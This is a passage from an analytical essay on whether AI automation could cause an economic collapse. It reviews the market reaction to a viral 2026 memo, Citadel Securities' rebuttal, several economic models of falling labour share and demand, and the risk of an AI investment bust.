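Shares fell on Monday 23 February, the day after the memo was published. According to McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, the Dow lost 1.7% and investors lost about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour. The S&P 500 fell about 1%. The Edge Singapore reported drops of more than 6.5% for DoorDash and American Express, which both do badly in the memo. KKR and Blackstone, which appear in its section on private credit, lost at least 6%.

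Investors had other worries that day. Horner (2026) reported in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* that President Trump had moved to raise global tariffs to 15%. Anthropic also announced that its coding agent could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Shares in IBM, which the memo doesn't mention, fell 13%, their worst day since 2000. Bank shares fell slightly more than software shares, according to figures in TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*. That fits van Geelen's story of losses spreading into finance, but banks also depend heavily on COBOL.

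The timing suggests that the essay was not the only cause of the market's fall. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the essay had been public since Sunday. Investors were already nervous. On 12 February, ten days before the essay was published, the index had fallen 1.6% on fears that AI would displace existing businesses, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

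The best evidence that the essay moved share prices is the mix of companies that fell. As McLean pointed out, a meal delivery app, a credit card company and a private equity firm had little in common except that the essay mentioned them all. The essay probably explains a good deal of DoorDash's fall, very little of IBM's, and an unknown part of the wider market's. According to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*, Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he had given already anxious investors a starting point, and that he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had known shares would react.

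Shah's firm stood to gain from some of these falls. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that he said on television that the firm generally held bets against companies it expected AI to disrupt. He also called for a tax on windfall gains from AI. He described a milder scenario in which firms cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. Even if none of those workers found other jobs, unemployment would rise only to about 6.7%.

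By Thursday investors had the opposite fear, that spending on AI would not pay off. This drove technology shares down again after the chipmaker Nvidia reported its results, according to KRDO, a local news station.

### The reply from Citadel Securities

Two days after the memo appeared, Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, published a reply by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight first objected to how fast the memo has AI spreading. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off as the remaining uses become less profitable. He cited St. Louis Fed survey data in which the share of people using AI for work every day was roughly steady. Even if AI helps to improve itself, legal review, management decisions and limited budgets still slow its adoption at each company. Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually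 Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, adds that firms have to redesign their work and settle who is liable for mistakes before they can automate much.

This is a strong objection to the dates. If the same layoffs took fifteen years instead of two, retirements and new jobs would absorb many of them. But slower adoption wouldn't stop the spiral, and the survey data are weaker evidence than they look. The survey counts people who use AI. It wouldn't count an agent that does a laid-off clerk's work, so employers could cut staff while daily use stayed flat.

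Flight's second point is that the price of computing would act as a brake. Replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than AI uses now. If every firm tried it at once, the price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks, and firms would stop automating those tasks. The LessWrong author, who is far more bullish about AI, agreed that there wouldn't be enough computing power for the story to happen on schedule.

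So the cost of computing does slow the spiral, at least for a few years. This effect weakens as companies build data centres and AI gets more efficient. It also protects jobs better than pay. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the computing needed to do a $90,000 job costs $60,000. The worker can keep the job by accepting $60,000, but the pay they can ask for falls as computing gets cheaper.

The third point is that if firms can make the same things at lower cost, competition pushes prices down and everyone's money buys more. Citadel Securities therefore treats AI as a gain in real income. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, reported similar objections from other Wall Street economists. The LessWrong author applied the argument to the memo's examples. Cheaper software helps every business that buys it, much as a tax cut would, and a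 customer whose agent cancels a forgotten subscription has money for something they want.

This seriously weakens the link between lost wages and lost spending, because van Geelen counts what companies lose and mostly ignores what their customers save. It weakens the mortgage link much less, because debts don't shrink when prices fall. The former product manager earns $45,000. If her mortgage costs $4,000 a month, she owes $48,000 a year, so she can't keep up the payments even if groceries get cheaper. Falling prices also made debts harder to repay in the 1930s.

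Flight's fourth point is that profits don't vanish, because the machines' owners can spend them, reinvest them or pay tax on them. Van Geelen's narrator, by contrast, jokes that machines spend nothing on luxuries, and uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among people. But total output equals total spending by definition, so Flight concludes that output can't rise while aggregate demand collapses.

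He is right about Ghost GDP, but the same rule allows a recession. If owners save more than firms want to invest, shops are left with unsold goods, firms produce less, and output and spending balance again at a lower level. Van Geelen's story includes two quarters of falling output, so its recession is possible, even though its narrator is wrong to say later that "the output is still there". Working out how much owners would have to save takes a formal model of the loop, such as *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026).

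The profits would most likely go into investment. Johnson argues that firms would cut back on AI when their customers disappeared, which would slow the spiral. Van Geelen's answer about the $100 million payroll works for a firm that replaces staff with AI, but less well for the companies that build data centres, which in his story still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter during a slump. Those companies need to believe that their own customers will still be able to pay. If they lost that belief and stopped building, automation would slow, but the economy would also lose one of its main sources of demand.

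Finally, Flight pointed to the labour market of early 2026. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, data centres were creating construction jobs, and Americans were starting more businesses. This shows that the spiral hadn't begun, as van Geelen himself had written at the end of the memo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treats the postings as rebutting a claim that software jobs were already collapsing, but the memo dates that collapse to late 2026.

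Flight ends with the conditions for a lasting slump. Adoption would have to speed up sharply, AI replace nearly all labour, governments do nothing, investment absorb almost none of the profits, and computing power grow without limit. These are reasonable conditions for a permanent fall in demand, but a severe recession needs much less. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without near-total automation. His reply doesn't rule out the wide range of bad outcomes between the memo's 10.2% unemployment and the near-total automation he describes.

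### Growth without higher wages

Even if all of Flight's points are correct, most people could still gain nothing. In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in a message to the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong in the days after the memo.

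An Engels' pause can happen without a crash or a shortage of demand, because business owners do the extra spending and investing. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46%, as in the memo, output would have to grow by 22% just to keep workers' total pay the same. A country could therefore grow strongly for several years without any rise in the average worker's pay.

There are signs of something similar today. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February 2026 that profits were rising relative to wages. Allen told Armstrong that he thinks the current pause in the United States and Britain began in the early 1970s. If so, AI didn't start it but could prolong or worsen it.

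Engels' pause doesn't support the displacement spiral, however, because people with stagnant pay can usually keep up their mortgage payments, unlike people whose pay drops by three quarters. It also isn't a collapse in the sense used here, since incomes stop rising rather than fall, and the original pause ended when British wages began to grow later in the nineteenth century. But it does show why the usual reply to van Geelen isn't reassuring. Economists can show that productivity booms make a country richer without showing that they make its workers richer within their working lives.

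### Will people find things to buy, and work to do?

In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, answered no. If AI changed the world faster than he finds plausible, he argued, there would be incredible new things to buy, and people would want them badly enough to spend even while prices were falling. Flight similarly noted that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work fifteen hours a week by the early twenty-first century, but people wanted more goods instead of that much leisure.

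Cowen's argument is most convincing about shareholders, who might otherwise save their gains. It is much weaker for people who have lost their income, because they can't afford the new products, however good they are. If he is right, total spending holds up while displaced workers are poor, which looks more like an Engels' pause than a depression.

Other economists were harsher, as titles such as Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* and Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) show. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, was more polite. In a post quoted by Axios, he said thinking through the risks was useful, but that by default he assumes a new shock won't be fundamentally different from earlier ones.

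Van Geelen had tried to answer this objection in advance. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. But he argued that every new job past technologies created needed a person to do it, whereas AI is improving at the tasks displaced workers would move into. That is a good reason to distrust the historical record if AI becomes as capable as he imagines. If AI stays unreliable at a large share of tasks, however, people would find work doing those.

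### Who keeps the savings?

The memo is inconsistent about what AI costs. Near the end, the narrator says an AI agent can do the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, which is $2,400 a year, or 1.3% of her salary. Yet the narrator also says the gains from AI go almost entirely to the AI companies and the owners of computing power, who would receive very little at that price. Her employer would keep the other 98.7% at first, but would have to pass much of it on to customers once its competitors had the same agent.

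The price of AI is much higher in the earlier example of the $100 million payroll, where the company replaces $30 million of wages with $15 million of AI, or $50 for every $100. The LessWrong author thought this price couldn't last, and that firms would soon pay $7 and then 70 cents to replace $100 of labour. Competition would force AI companies to charge less, much as it hurts DoorDash in the memo.

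Rajan thinks Citrini is too pessimistic about speed but "not pessimistic enough" about some other things. In his darker scenario, competition fails because a few AI companies are so far ahead that they can keep their prices high. Client firms still pay because AI lets them shed staff. If they pay $90 to replace $100 of labour, they save only $10, so their customers see little benefit from lower prices, and the $90 goes to a small number of employees and shareholders at the AI companies. Flight's third point, that cheaper goods make up for lost wages, then mostly fails, and the outcome depends on what those shareholders do with the money.

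In Chicago Booth's competitive alternative, no AI company pulls ahead. White-collar workers might lose just as many jobs, but because AI is cheap, client firms cut their prices and expand, and some hire. Rajan thinks current trends make this outcome more likely than an oligopoly. He suggests that governments could encourage it by regulating AI prices or refusing to protect developers from companies that copy their models.

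He is less confident that governments could help the people who lose out. They would struggle to tell workers displaced by AI from those laid off for ordinary reasons, so he expects pressure for generous benefits for everyone without a job. If many jobs still needed people, those benefits would force employers to offer higher wages, which might lead them to create fewer jobs. He therefore thinks policy would be hardest if unemployment were large but far from universal, which is roughly what van Geelen's memo describes.

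## Do economic models support a collapse in spending?

Several economic models produce a slump when people lose their wages to AI, but only with a further assumption. In most of these models, the assumption is that the people who receive the money instead neither spend nor invest it. Frank Flight made much the same point in his reply for Citadel Securities, and a small example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

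In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. Households spend 90% of wages and 40% of profits, so they buy 70 of the 100. Investing firms, the government and foreign customers buy the other 30. AI then moves ten points of income from wages to profits, the same drop in the labour share that Citrini Research imagined between 2024 and 2028. Households now spend 45 from wages and 20 from profits, so their total spending falls from 70 to 65.

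| | Before | After, if others fill the gap | After, if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 42.9 |
| Profits | 40 | 50 | 42.9 |
| Household spending | 70 | 65 | 55.7 |
| Investment, government and exports | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 85.7 |

Somebody else has to buy the missing 5. If nobody does, each cut in production lowers incomes and spending again, until output settles about 14% lower. That is more than three times the fall of 2008–09 and half the fall in the Great Depression. The last column assumes that investment stays the same. In practice, firms would probably invest less as sales fell, which would deepen the slump, while unemployment benefits would soften it.

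A 5% gap in an economy the size of America's is about $1.5 trillion a year. That is 14 times the record annual pace of data centre construction reported for October 2026, though the construction figure excludes the computers inside. If the labour share took ten years to fall far enough to open this gap, other spending would have to grow by an extra $150 billion each year, which is far easier to imagine.

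Lower prices help less than they seem to. If prices fall by 7%, the 65 that households spend buys as much as 70 did before. But lower prices also reduce sellers' income. If firms sell the same goods for 7% less, total income falls by 7%, and households still spend only 65% of it. The shortfall in spending closes if people respond to lower prices by spending a larger share of their income, if they spend more because their existing savings buy more, or if foreigners buy more. Low inflation would also give the central bank room to cut interest rates.

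### Why firms might automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would automate their way into a slump they can all see coming. They argue that a firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the worker was also its rivals' customer. Economists call this a demand externality, a cost that falls on other firms through lost sales.

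Suppose ten equal firms share a market and each worker earns 100. AI can do one worker's job for 60, which saves the employer 40. The worker then spends 60 less on the industry's goods. Each firm loses 6 in sales, so the employer gains 34 while the industry as a whole loses 20. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves 40 but loses 60 in sales. A firm that kept its worker would do even worse, since its rivals' layoffs would cost it 54 and it would save nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

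The example, like the model, counts every lost sale as lost profit. A real firm that sells less also buys fewer materials, so its profit would fall by less.

In the general version, s is the saving per automated task, ℓ is the spending lost per task, and N is the number of firms. A fourth quantity, k, measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Each firm then automates this share of its tasks:

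(s − ℓ/N) / k

The share that would maximise the industry's total profit is lower:

(s − ℓ) / k

The difference between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears all the lost sales, and it grows as the number of competitors rises. This contradicts the usual view that competition protects the public. Firms also can't solve the problem by agreeing to automate less, because automating is profitable for each firm whatever the others do.

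The spending lost per automated task depends on the wage, the share of income workers spend in the industry, and how much of their lost pay they recover through new jobs or benefits. In one illustration in the paper, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. Automating a task then saves 70% of the wage and reduces spending in the industry by 35% of the wage. With seven firms and k set at one year's wage, the paper's formulas imply that the firms automate 65% of tasks, although they would earn the most if they all automated 35%. Their profit is still higher than if none had automated, but the gain is only about a quarter of what it would have been at 35%.

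So the trap is milder in that illustration than in the ten-firm example, where everyone loses. The severe version requires AI that is only a little cheaper than people. If AI's cost in the ten-firm example fell from 60 to 10, each replacement would save 90, and the owners as a group would gain 30 even after losing 60 of sales, though the workers would be just as badly off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that better AI makes the problem worse, and they are right in one respect. When AI also raises output per task, each firm automates more to take sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out once all of them have done it.

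Their policy results follow from the same arithmetic. The next table applies several policies to the ten-firm example.

| Policy | Gain to the firm from replacing one worker | Gain to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | −20 |
| Universal basic income (the same payment to everyone) | 34 | −20 |
| 25% tax on profits | 25.5 | −20 before tax |
| Retraining that restores half the lost spending | 37 | 10 |
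| Pact between five of the ten firms | 10 for the pact as a whole | −20 |
| Tax of 54 on each replacement | −20, so the firm keeps the worker | 0 |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so it doesn't change the decision. It could even increase automation by attracting new firms and so adding competition. A profit tax takes only part of the gain from automating. Retraining slightly increases firms' incentive to automate, but it reduces the harm when they do. Giving workers a share of profits narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and no firm would volunteer because most of the extra spending would go to its rivals.

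Only the tax on automation makes the firm face the full cost of its decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax authority would have trouble measuring automation, and that a country acting alone could drive it abroad. They also rank the policies by how well they address a single problem, and acknowledge that a basic income could keep millions of people out of poverty even if it did nothing to slow automation.

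The basic model's weakest assumption is that none of the 100 the worker used to earn leads to new spending, whether it becomes profit (40) or goes to the AI supplier (60). This is reasonable for a single industry, because a call centre's payments for AI go to companies elsewhere, but not for a whole economy, where the builders, engineers and power companies who receive the money spend some of it. An extension of the model lets the industry's owners spend part of their profits, which narrows the gap. But in the ten-firm example they would have to spend one and a half times what they saved to close it, because the extension still treats the supplier's 60 as unspent.

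Output never falls in the basic model either. A task yields the same amount whether a person or a machine does it, and prices drop until customers buy everything produced. The paper makes a good case that competition could push automation too far and squeeze profits, but a depression would also require firms to respond to weak sales by producing less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for profits that shrink during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors, since cost-cutting technology ordinarily raises profits.

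### A spiral with a missing proof

Xupeng Chen, a researcher in New York University's electrical and computer engineering department, models the displacement spiral in his paper *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. Output does respond to demand in his model, which he calls a stress test. The labour share falls as AI replaces workers, falls further when disappointing sales push firms to automate, and rises as new tasks appear for people.

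Chen describes three regimes. In the first, new tasks appear at least as fast as AI removes old ones, and the labour share holds steady or rises. In the second, displacement is faster than that, but the labour share settles at a lower level. In the third, AI improves so quickly that weak sales and automation feed each other until the labour share reaches zero, unless the government steps in. The boundary between the second and third regimes is a rate of AI improvement:

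g* = f′ × (1 − βc)/(βc) × (1 + ρ/(d·f′))

Here f′ measures how strongly AI progress leads to replacement, β measures how strongly weak sales push firms to automate, c is the share of wages that workers spend, ρ is the pace at which new tasks appear, and d is the share of automatable tasks that firms automate. When new tasks appear faster, the threshold rises, so the economy can cope with faster AI progress.

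The proof printed in the paper doesn't establish this result. Chen considers a small disturbance to the labour share, which fades if a number called the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. His printed eigenvalue is −(d·f′ − ρ′ + βc), where ρ′ is the response of new tasks. Faster displacement increases d·f′ and makes the eigenvalue more negative, so by this formula it makes the economy more stable. Chen claims the opposite in the next sentence. The formula also implies that a stronger push from weak sales is stabilising, although that push is supposed to cause the spiral. Setting the eigenvalue to zero doesn't produce the threshold formula either. Chen refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, which may correct the signs.

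The threshold also conflicts with the simulations. Chen's values for f′, β and c are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.85, which give a threshold of about 44% a year, and new tasks raise it further. In his three scenarios, AI improves by 5%, 20% and 40% a year. All three rates are below the threshold, yet he presents the 40% scenario as an example of the explosive regime. Even in the 20% scenario, the labour share heads towards zero if the government does nothing.

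It is also unclear what a rate of 20% would mean outside the model. Chen bases his range on work by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has been doubling in less than a year for several years, so the growth rate on that measure is above 100%. On many other measures it is much lower, so nobody could use the formula to work out which regime an actual economy was in.

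A deeper weakness is that Chen's paper doesn't explain how quickly firms learn to expect lower sales. It defines the pressure on firms as the gap between the sales they expected and the sales they got. If firms went on expecting the old level of sales, a fall in wages would lead to further falls, however slowly AI improved. If they learned to expect less, the pressure would disappear. Real firms would fall somewhere in between. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas avoid this problem because the firms in their model foresee everything and still automate too much.

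The simulations still show what Chen's assumptions imply. Over ten years without government help, consumption falls by 5% to 12% in the 20% scenario and by 15% to 30% in the 40% scenario, compared with a fall he puts at 5% in 2007–09. But he also writes that the labour share could drop by 20% to 40% in the 20% scenario. Under his spending formula, that would cut consumption by about 14% to 29% if output stayed the same, so the 5% to 12% range requires output to grow over the decade. Much of the drop in the labour share may not come from the spiral. If replacement rises in proportion to AI progress, his values lower the labour share from 56% to around 40% in a decade even without feedback from weak sales.

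Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen values. In the typical run new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. This is close to the 10% to 15% chance that James van Geelen gave his own scenario, but neither figure confirms the other, because the 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for his values. Wider or more pessimistic ranges would have produced more crises.

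Several of those values make a crisis more likely. For mathematical convenience, Chen makes the share of wages that workers spend and the share of profits that owners spend add up to 100%. He sets them at 85% and 15%, although he cites estimates of 30% to 40% for owners. Moving ten points of income from wages to profits therefore cuts spending by 7 points. If owners spent 35%, it would cut spending by 5 points. Chen acknowledges this, and also that a crisis requires several things to go wrong at once. With slow adoption, weak feedback and losses that aren't concentrated among big spenders, his model's result is close to the estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.7% to 1.6% to GDP over a decade.

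Chen defines "Ghost GDP" more sensibly than the Citrini memo does, as the growth of output minus the growth of total wages. If output grows by 3% and wages by 1%, Ghost GDP is 2%, and no money has gone missing. He is less convincing when he links it to the velocity of money, which is the value of output divided by the amount of money in the economy. Velocity fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, which he sees as consistent with income moving from workers to owners. But central banks created a great deal of money in those years, and that lowers velocity by itself.

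His treatment of debt is stronger. He considers a borrower whose annual income is 1.5 times their debt payments and who has a 2.1% chance of default. If the borrower's income falls permanently by 20%, the chance rises to about 18%. If it falls by 30%, the chance is about 40%. Losses on loans can therefore rise much faster than losses of income. A national mortgage crisis would still require many borrowers to lose income permanently and at the same time, with no way to renegotiate. House prices fell by 40% in Detroit as the car industry shrank in the 2000s and by 30% in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s, but Chen says shocks like these can stay local.

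In Chen's simulations, policy works better when it comes sooner. In the 20% scenario, transfers worth about a tenth of output (roughly $3 trillion a year for the United States) keep the labour share above 40% if they begin within six months. Transfers of 3% of output that arrive after more than two years don't prevent the labour share from falling by over 40%. The model overstates the effect of transfers, though, because it counts the whole payment as added spending. By Chen's figures, moving a dollar from owners to workers raises spending by only 70 cents, because workers save some of it and owners would have spent a little.

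### When too little saving is the problem

In the models discussed so far, owners save too much, but *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes an economy that shrinks because people save too little. Firms produce goods with machines and computer code, and skilled workers write the code. When a technical advance makes code last longer, these workers' pay rises at first because their code is useful for more years. But old code then piles up and competes with new code, and their pay falls.

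Young people in the model save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the next generation's machines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they save 30% of their pay. If pay falls from 100 to 80, savings fall from 30 to 24, and the next generation has a fifth fewer machines. It then produces and earns less, so it also saves less. Later generations can end up poorer than if the advance had never happened, which Benzell and his co-authors call immiserating growth.

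Older people, who already own machines and code when the change comes, benefit from it. Many models of automation can't show this conflict between generations. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, contrasts *Robots Are Us* with the well-known model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats the whole population as a single agent. Sachs et al. explain in a book chapter on robots that if one person who lives for ever receives both wages and profits, the split between the two hardly matters.

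The result depends on its assumptions. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), a companion paper with a simpler model, found that better robots are more likely to harm the young and later generations if people save little or if buyers readily switch from goods only people can make to goods robots can make. In some versions of the model, a small improvement in robots makes later generations poorer and a large one makes them richer. A country could therefore become poorer with mediocre robots and recover once they got much better.

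*Robots Are Us* makes the doubtful assumption that wage earners do the saving. Rich shareholders save a large part of their income, and they can leave machines and shares to their children. If they reinvested their gains from automation, the stock of machines wouldn't shrink. The demand models assume almost the reverse of *Robots Are Us*, that owners spend hardly any of their gains. Too little saving and too little spending can't both be severe problems among the same people at the same time, so citing these papers together as independent evidence for a collapse overstates the case.

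Their remedies differ too. *Robots Are Us* favours redistribution between generations and skill groups, designed so that the young can keep saving. Sachs and colleagues also found that moving income between generations can make every generation better off. In *Robots Are Us*, a blunter measure such as forcing companies to make their code free can make matters worse, presumably because it removes the reward for writing more.

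The same kind of decline could happen through skills instead of machines. Junior lawyers and programmers learn by doing routine tasks. If AI takes over those tasks, fewer people may learn to do senior work, and output could eventually fall even though every firm saved money at first. This would take decades to show, and would happen only if AI remained unable to do the senior work.

### Will investment fill the gap?

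The standard objection to the demand models is that saved profits can fund investment, which would replace the lost consumer spending. Owners who don't spend their profits put the money in a bank or buy bonds and shares. This makes borrowing cheaper, which encourages firms to invest, and the central bank can speed up the process by cutting interest rates. In the example at the start of this section, total spending holds up if investment rises by 5, even if the people who lost their wages are given nothing.

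The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked out what it would take for this to fail. He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, so the workers move to the coconut groves, and then machines take over the groves too. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, a total of 200 items, while the machines could supply 10,000. Nobody builds more machines, because the workers, who would like more food, have no money.

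The workers on the island could avoid ruin by fishing for themselves and trading with each other, as long as the owners didn't control all the nets, boats and trees. Full automation leads to ruin in this story only because a few people own everything that others need to support themselves. That condition might fit a modern city better than an island, since an unemployed clerk who lives in a flat can't grow food there.

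Imas then turns the island into a model. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Households also buy a fixed amount whatever they earn, which starts at 38 when output is 100. Advanced AI cuts the labour share of income from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so the fixed amount rises only to 40. Output falls by 48%.

The result depends almost entirely on that rise from 38 to 40. To keep output at 100 with a labour share of 5%, the fixed amount would have to double, to about 76. If it rose only to 40, output would shrink as soon as the labour share fell below 57%, so a small loss of wages would be enough. Imas doubts that people run out of wants in this way. His example of a limited want is lighting. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. Once they had enough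 light, they went on to want other things, such as air conditioning and foreign travel.

This version also leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, firms initially invest 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after the labour share collapses, they would have to invest more than 50%. Even China at the height of its building boom invested a little less than half of its output. Imas thinks firms couldn't find enough worth building, and in his calculation output falls from 100 to about 37, a far larger drop than in the Great Depression.

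The objection is strong if investment has to rise by 5 points, but very weak if it has to rise by more than 35. A moderate fall in the labour share looks manageable, particularly if it takes a decade. If most wages disappeared within a few years, firms would have to build on an unprecedented scale while their customers were going broke.

Interest rates may also be unable to fall far enough. Central banks can't push them much below zero, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to near zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. The objection can therefore fail after even a modest fall in wages, if rates are already low or a financial crisis has made lenders nervous. Governments could still borrow the idle savings and spend them.

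Imas, who says he isn't a macroeconomist, concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. He expects automation to be more gradual than in his example, and he thinks political pressure would bring in more generous benefits or a public investment fund before output fell. He warns that output can grow while people who have lost their wages suffer badly. His conclusion seems right for output in most plausible cases, but his point about political pressure depends on governments acting in time, which is disputed.

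Investment can also fill the gap in spending while eliminating more jobs. If firms use cheap loans to buy AI that replaces staff, spending holds up this year but wages fall further the next. Fornaro and Wolf argue in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that whether workers benefit from AI depends on the mix of macroeconomic policies that accompanies it. Chen similarly considers interest-rate cuts helpful but insufficient, since they can prevent a credit crunch but can't create tasks for people to do. He estimates that a central bank can act within weeks or months and that existing unemployment benefits respond almost at once, while new payments to households take one to three years and retraining takes three to ten.

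## Could a market crash or an attack on the financial system cause it instead?

A crash in AI share prices could cause a recession, which could become a depression if it brought down lenders or the lost jobs never came back. An attack on banks or payment systems could do damage faster, but the damage would probably end sooner. Neither route requires AI to replace most office workers. An investment bust would remove the spending that offsets lost wages in the models described above.

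### How much investors have at stake

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle will probably spend over $800 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry. For the first time, that would be more than the cash their businesses bring in. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, expects yearly investment by the American AI sector to rise from $700 billion in 2025 to nearly $2 trillion in 2028. The OECD figures are from Portfolio's *OECD* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the organisation's December outlook.

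Borrowing makes up the difference. In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies issued more than a third of all the bonds sold by American companies outside finance. If a company builds a useless data centre with its own profits, its shareholders bear most of the loss, but if it borrowed the money, the loss can pass to lenders, some of whom have borrowed too. The economist Charles Kindleberger described this pattern in a 1978 history of financial crises. As the Columbus Post summarises it, share prices can collapse while the debts from the boom remain.

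Some of the sales that support today's share prices come from deals between AI companies. Say a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer reports a successful fundraising, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The OECD thinks such arrangements may inflate both demand and share prices, and make it hard to tell who would bear the losses. Companies also keep some of their data centre leases off their balance sheets, so the usual measures may understate what they owe.

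To pay for all this, AI companies need several times their present revenue. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, puts their revenue at just under $300 billion a year and thinks $2 trillion to $3 trillion would justify the investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The Economist estimates that they need around $3 trillion by 2030, Truthdig reports. Revenue would have to grow by 60% to 80% a year to reach these levels in four years. New companies sometimes grow that fast, but hardly any have done so with sales already in the hundreds of billions. The Financial Times calculated that Anthropic alone would need revenue of $600 billion a year to earn a 20% return on its capital. By comparison, Alphabet, America's most profitable company, has revenue of about $470 billion.

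It isn't obvious where $3 trillion would come from. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Even if all of it grew faster by the top of that range, yearly output would be only about $2.9 trillion higher after four years, so AI companies would have to collect practically the entire gain to reach $3 trillion.

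Otherwise they would need money that firms now spend on something else, and the largest such expense is wages. Three trillion dollars is nearly a fifth of what all American workers earn. So if AI replaces few workers, the data centres probably won't pay for themselves. But AI could turn out to be much more productive than the OECD expects, or investors could settle for a poor return over many years without a crash.

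### From falling shares to falling output

Technology and semiconductor companies make up almost a third of the American stock market's value, up from a seventh ten years ago. If they lost 60% of their value and no other share moved, the whole market would fall by about 20%. In October 2026, J.P. Morgan found that 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2024, the Columbus Post reports.

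When share prices fall, people whose savings shrink spend a little less, even if their pay hasn't changed. Economists call this the wealth effect. If Americans cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose on shares, which is within the usual range of estimates, a loss of $1 trillion lowers spending by $30 billion a year.

Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a stock-market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or 2% of American output. Gopinath likewise estimated that growth would fall by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. The OECD expects the American economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027, according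 to HuffPost Greece's report on the same outlook, *Προειδοποίηση ΟΟΣΑ*. The drop in household spending alone would therefore bring growth close to zero.

Bernstein discussed a possible bust on 12 November 2026 with Jason Furman, who held the same White House post under President Obama, and Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. Bernstein thought an AI bubble was probable. Furman wouldn't rule one out, but he was wary of his own judgement, recalling that he had called Tesla a bubble in 2017. Krugman was also unsure.

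They agreed that a bust would hurt the United States mainly through the wealth effect. Lost data centre spending would matter less, because about 75% of data centre investment goes on imports, by Furman's estimate. If the five big spenders halved their $800 billion budget, foreign suppliers would lose $300 billion of sales at that ratio, and American suppliers would lose $100 billion, or 0.3% of American output. This calculation is rough, since not all of that budget goes on data centres in America. But the high import share explains why Krugman expects Taiwan and South Korea to be hit hardest by the drop in spending.

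Furman estimated that the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to American growth. Without it, growth in 2027 would be around 1.7% or 1.8%, which is slow but not a recession. Truthdig cites much higher estimates, which attribute about half of recent growth to AI investment, and warns of a global recession comparable to 2008. Those estimates may count the full value of imported equipment, although making it adds nothing to American output. Furman's figure seems the better guide to what America would lose directly, but it is of little help in judging the effects on banks or confidence.

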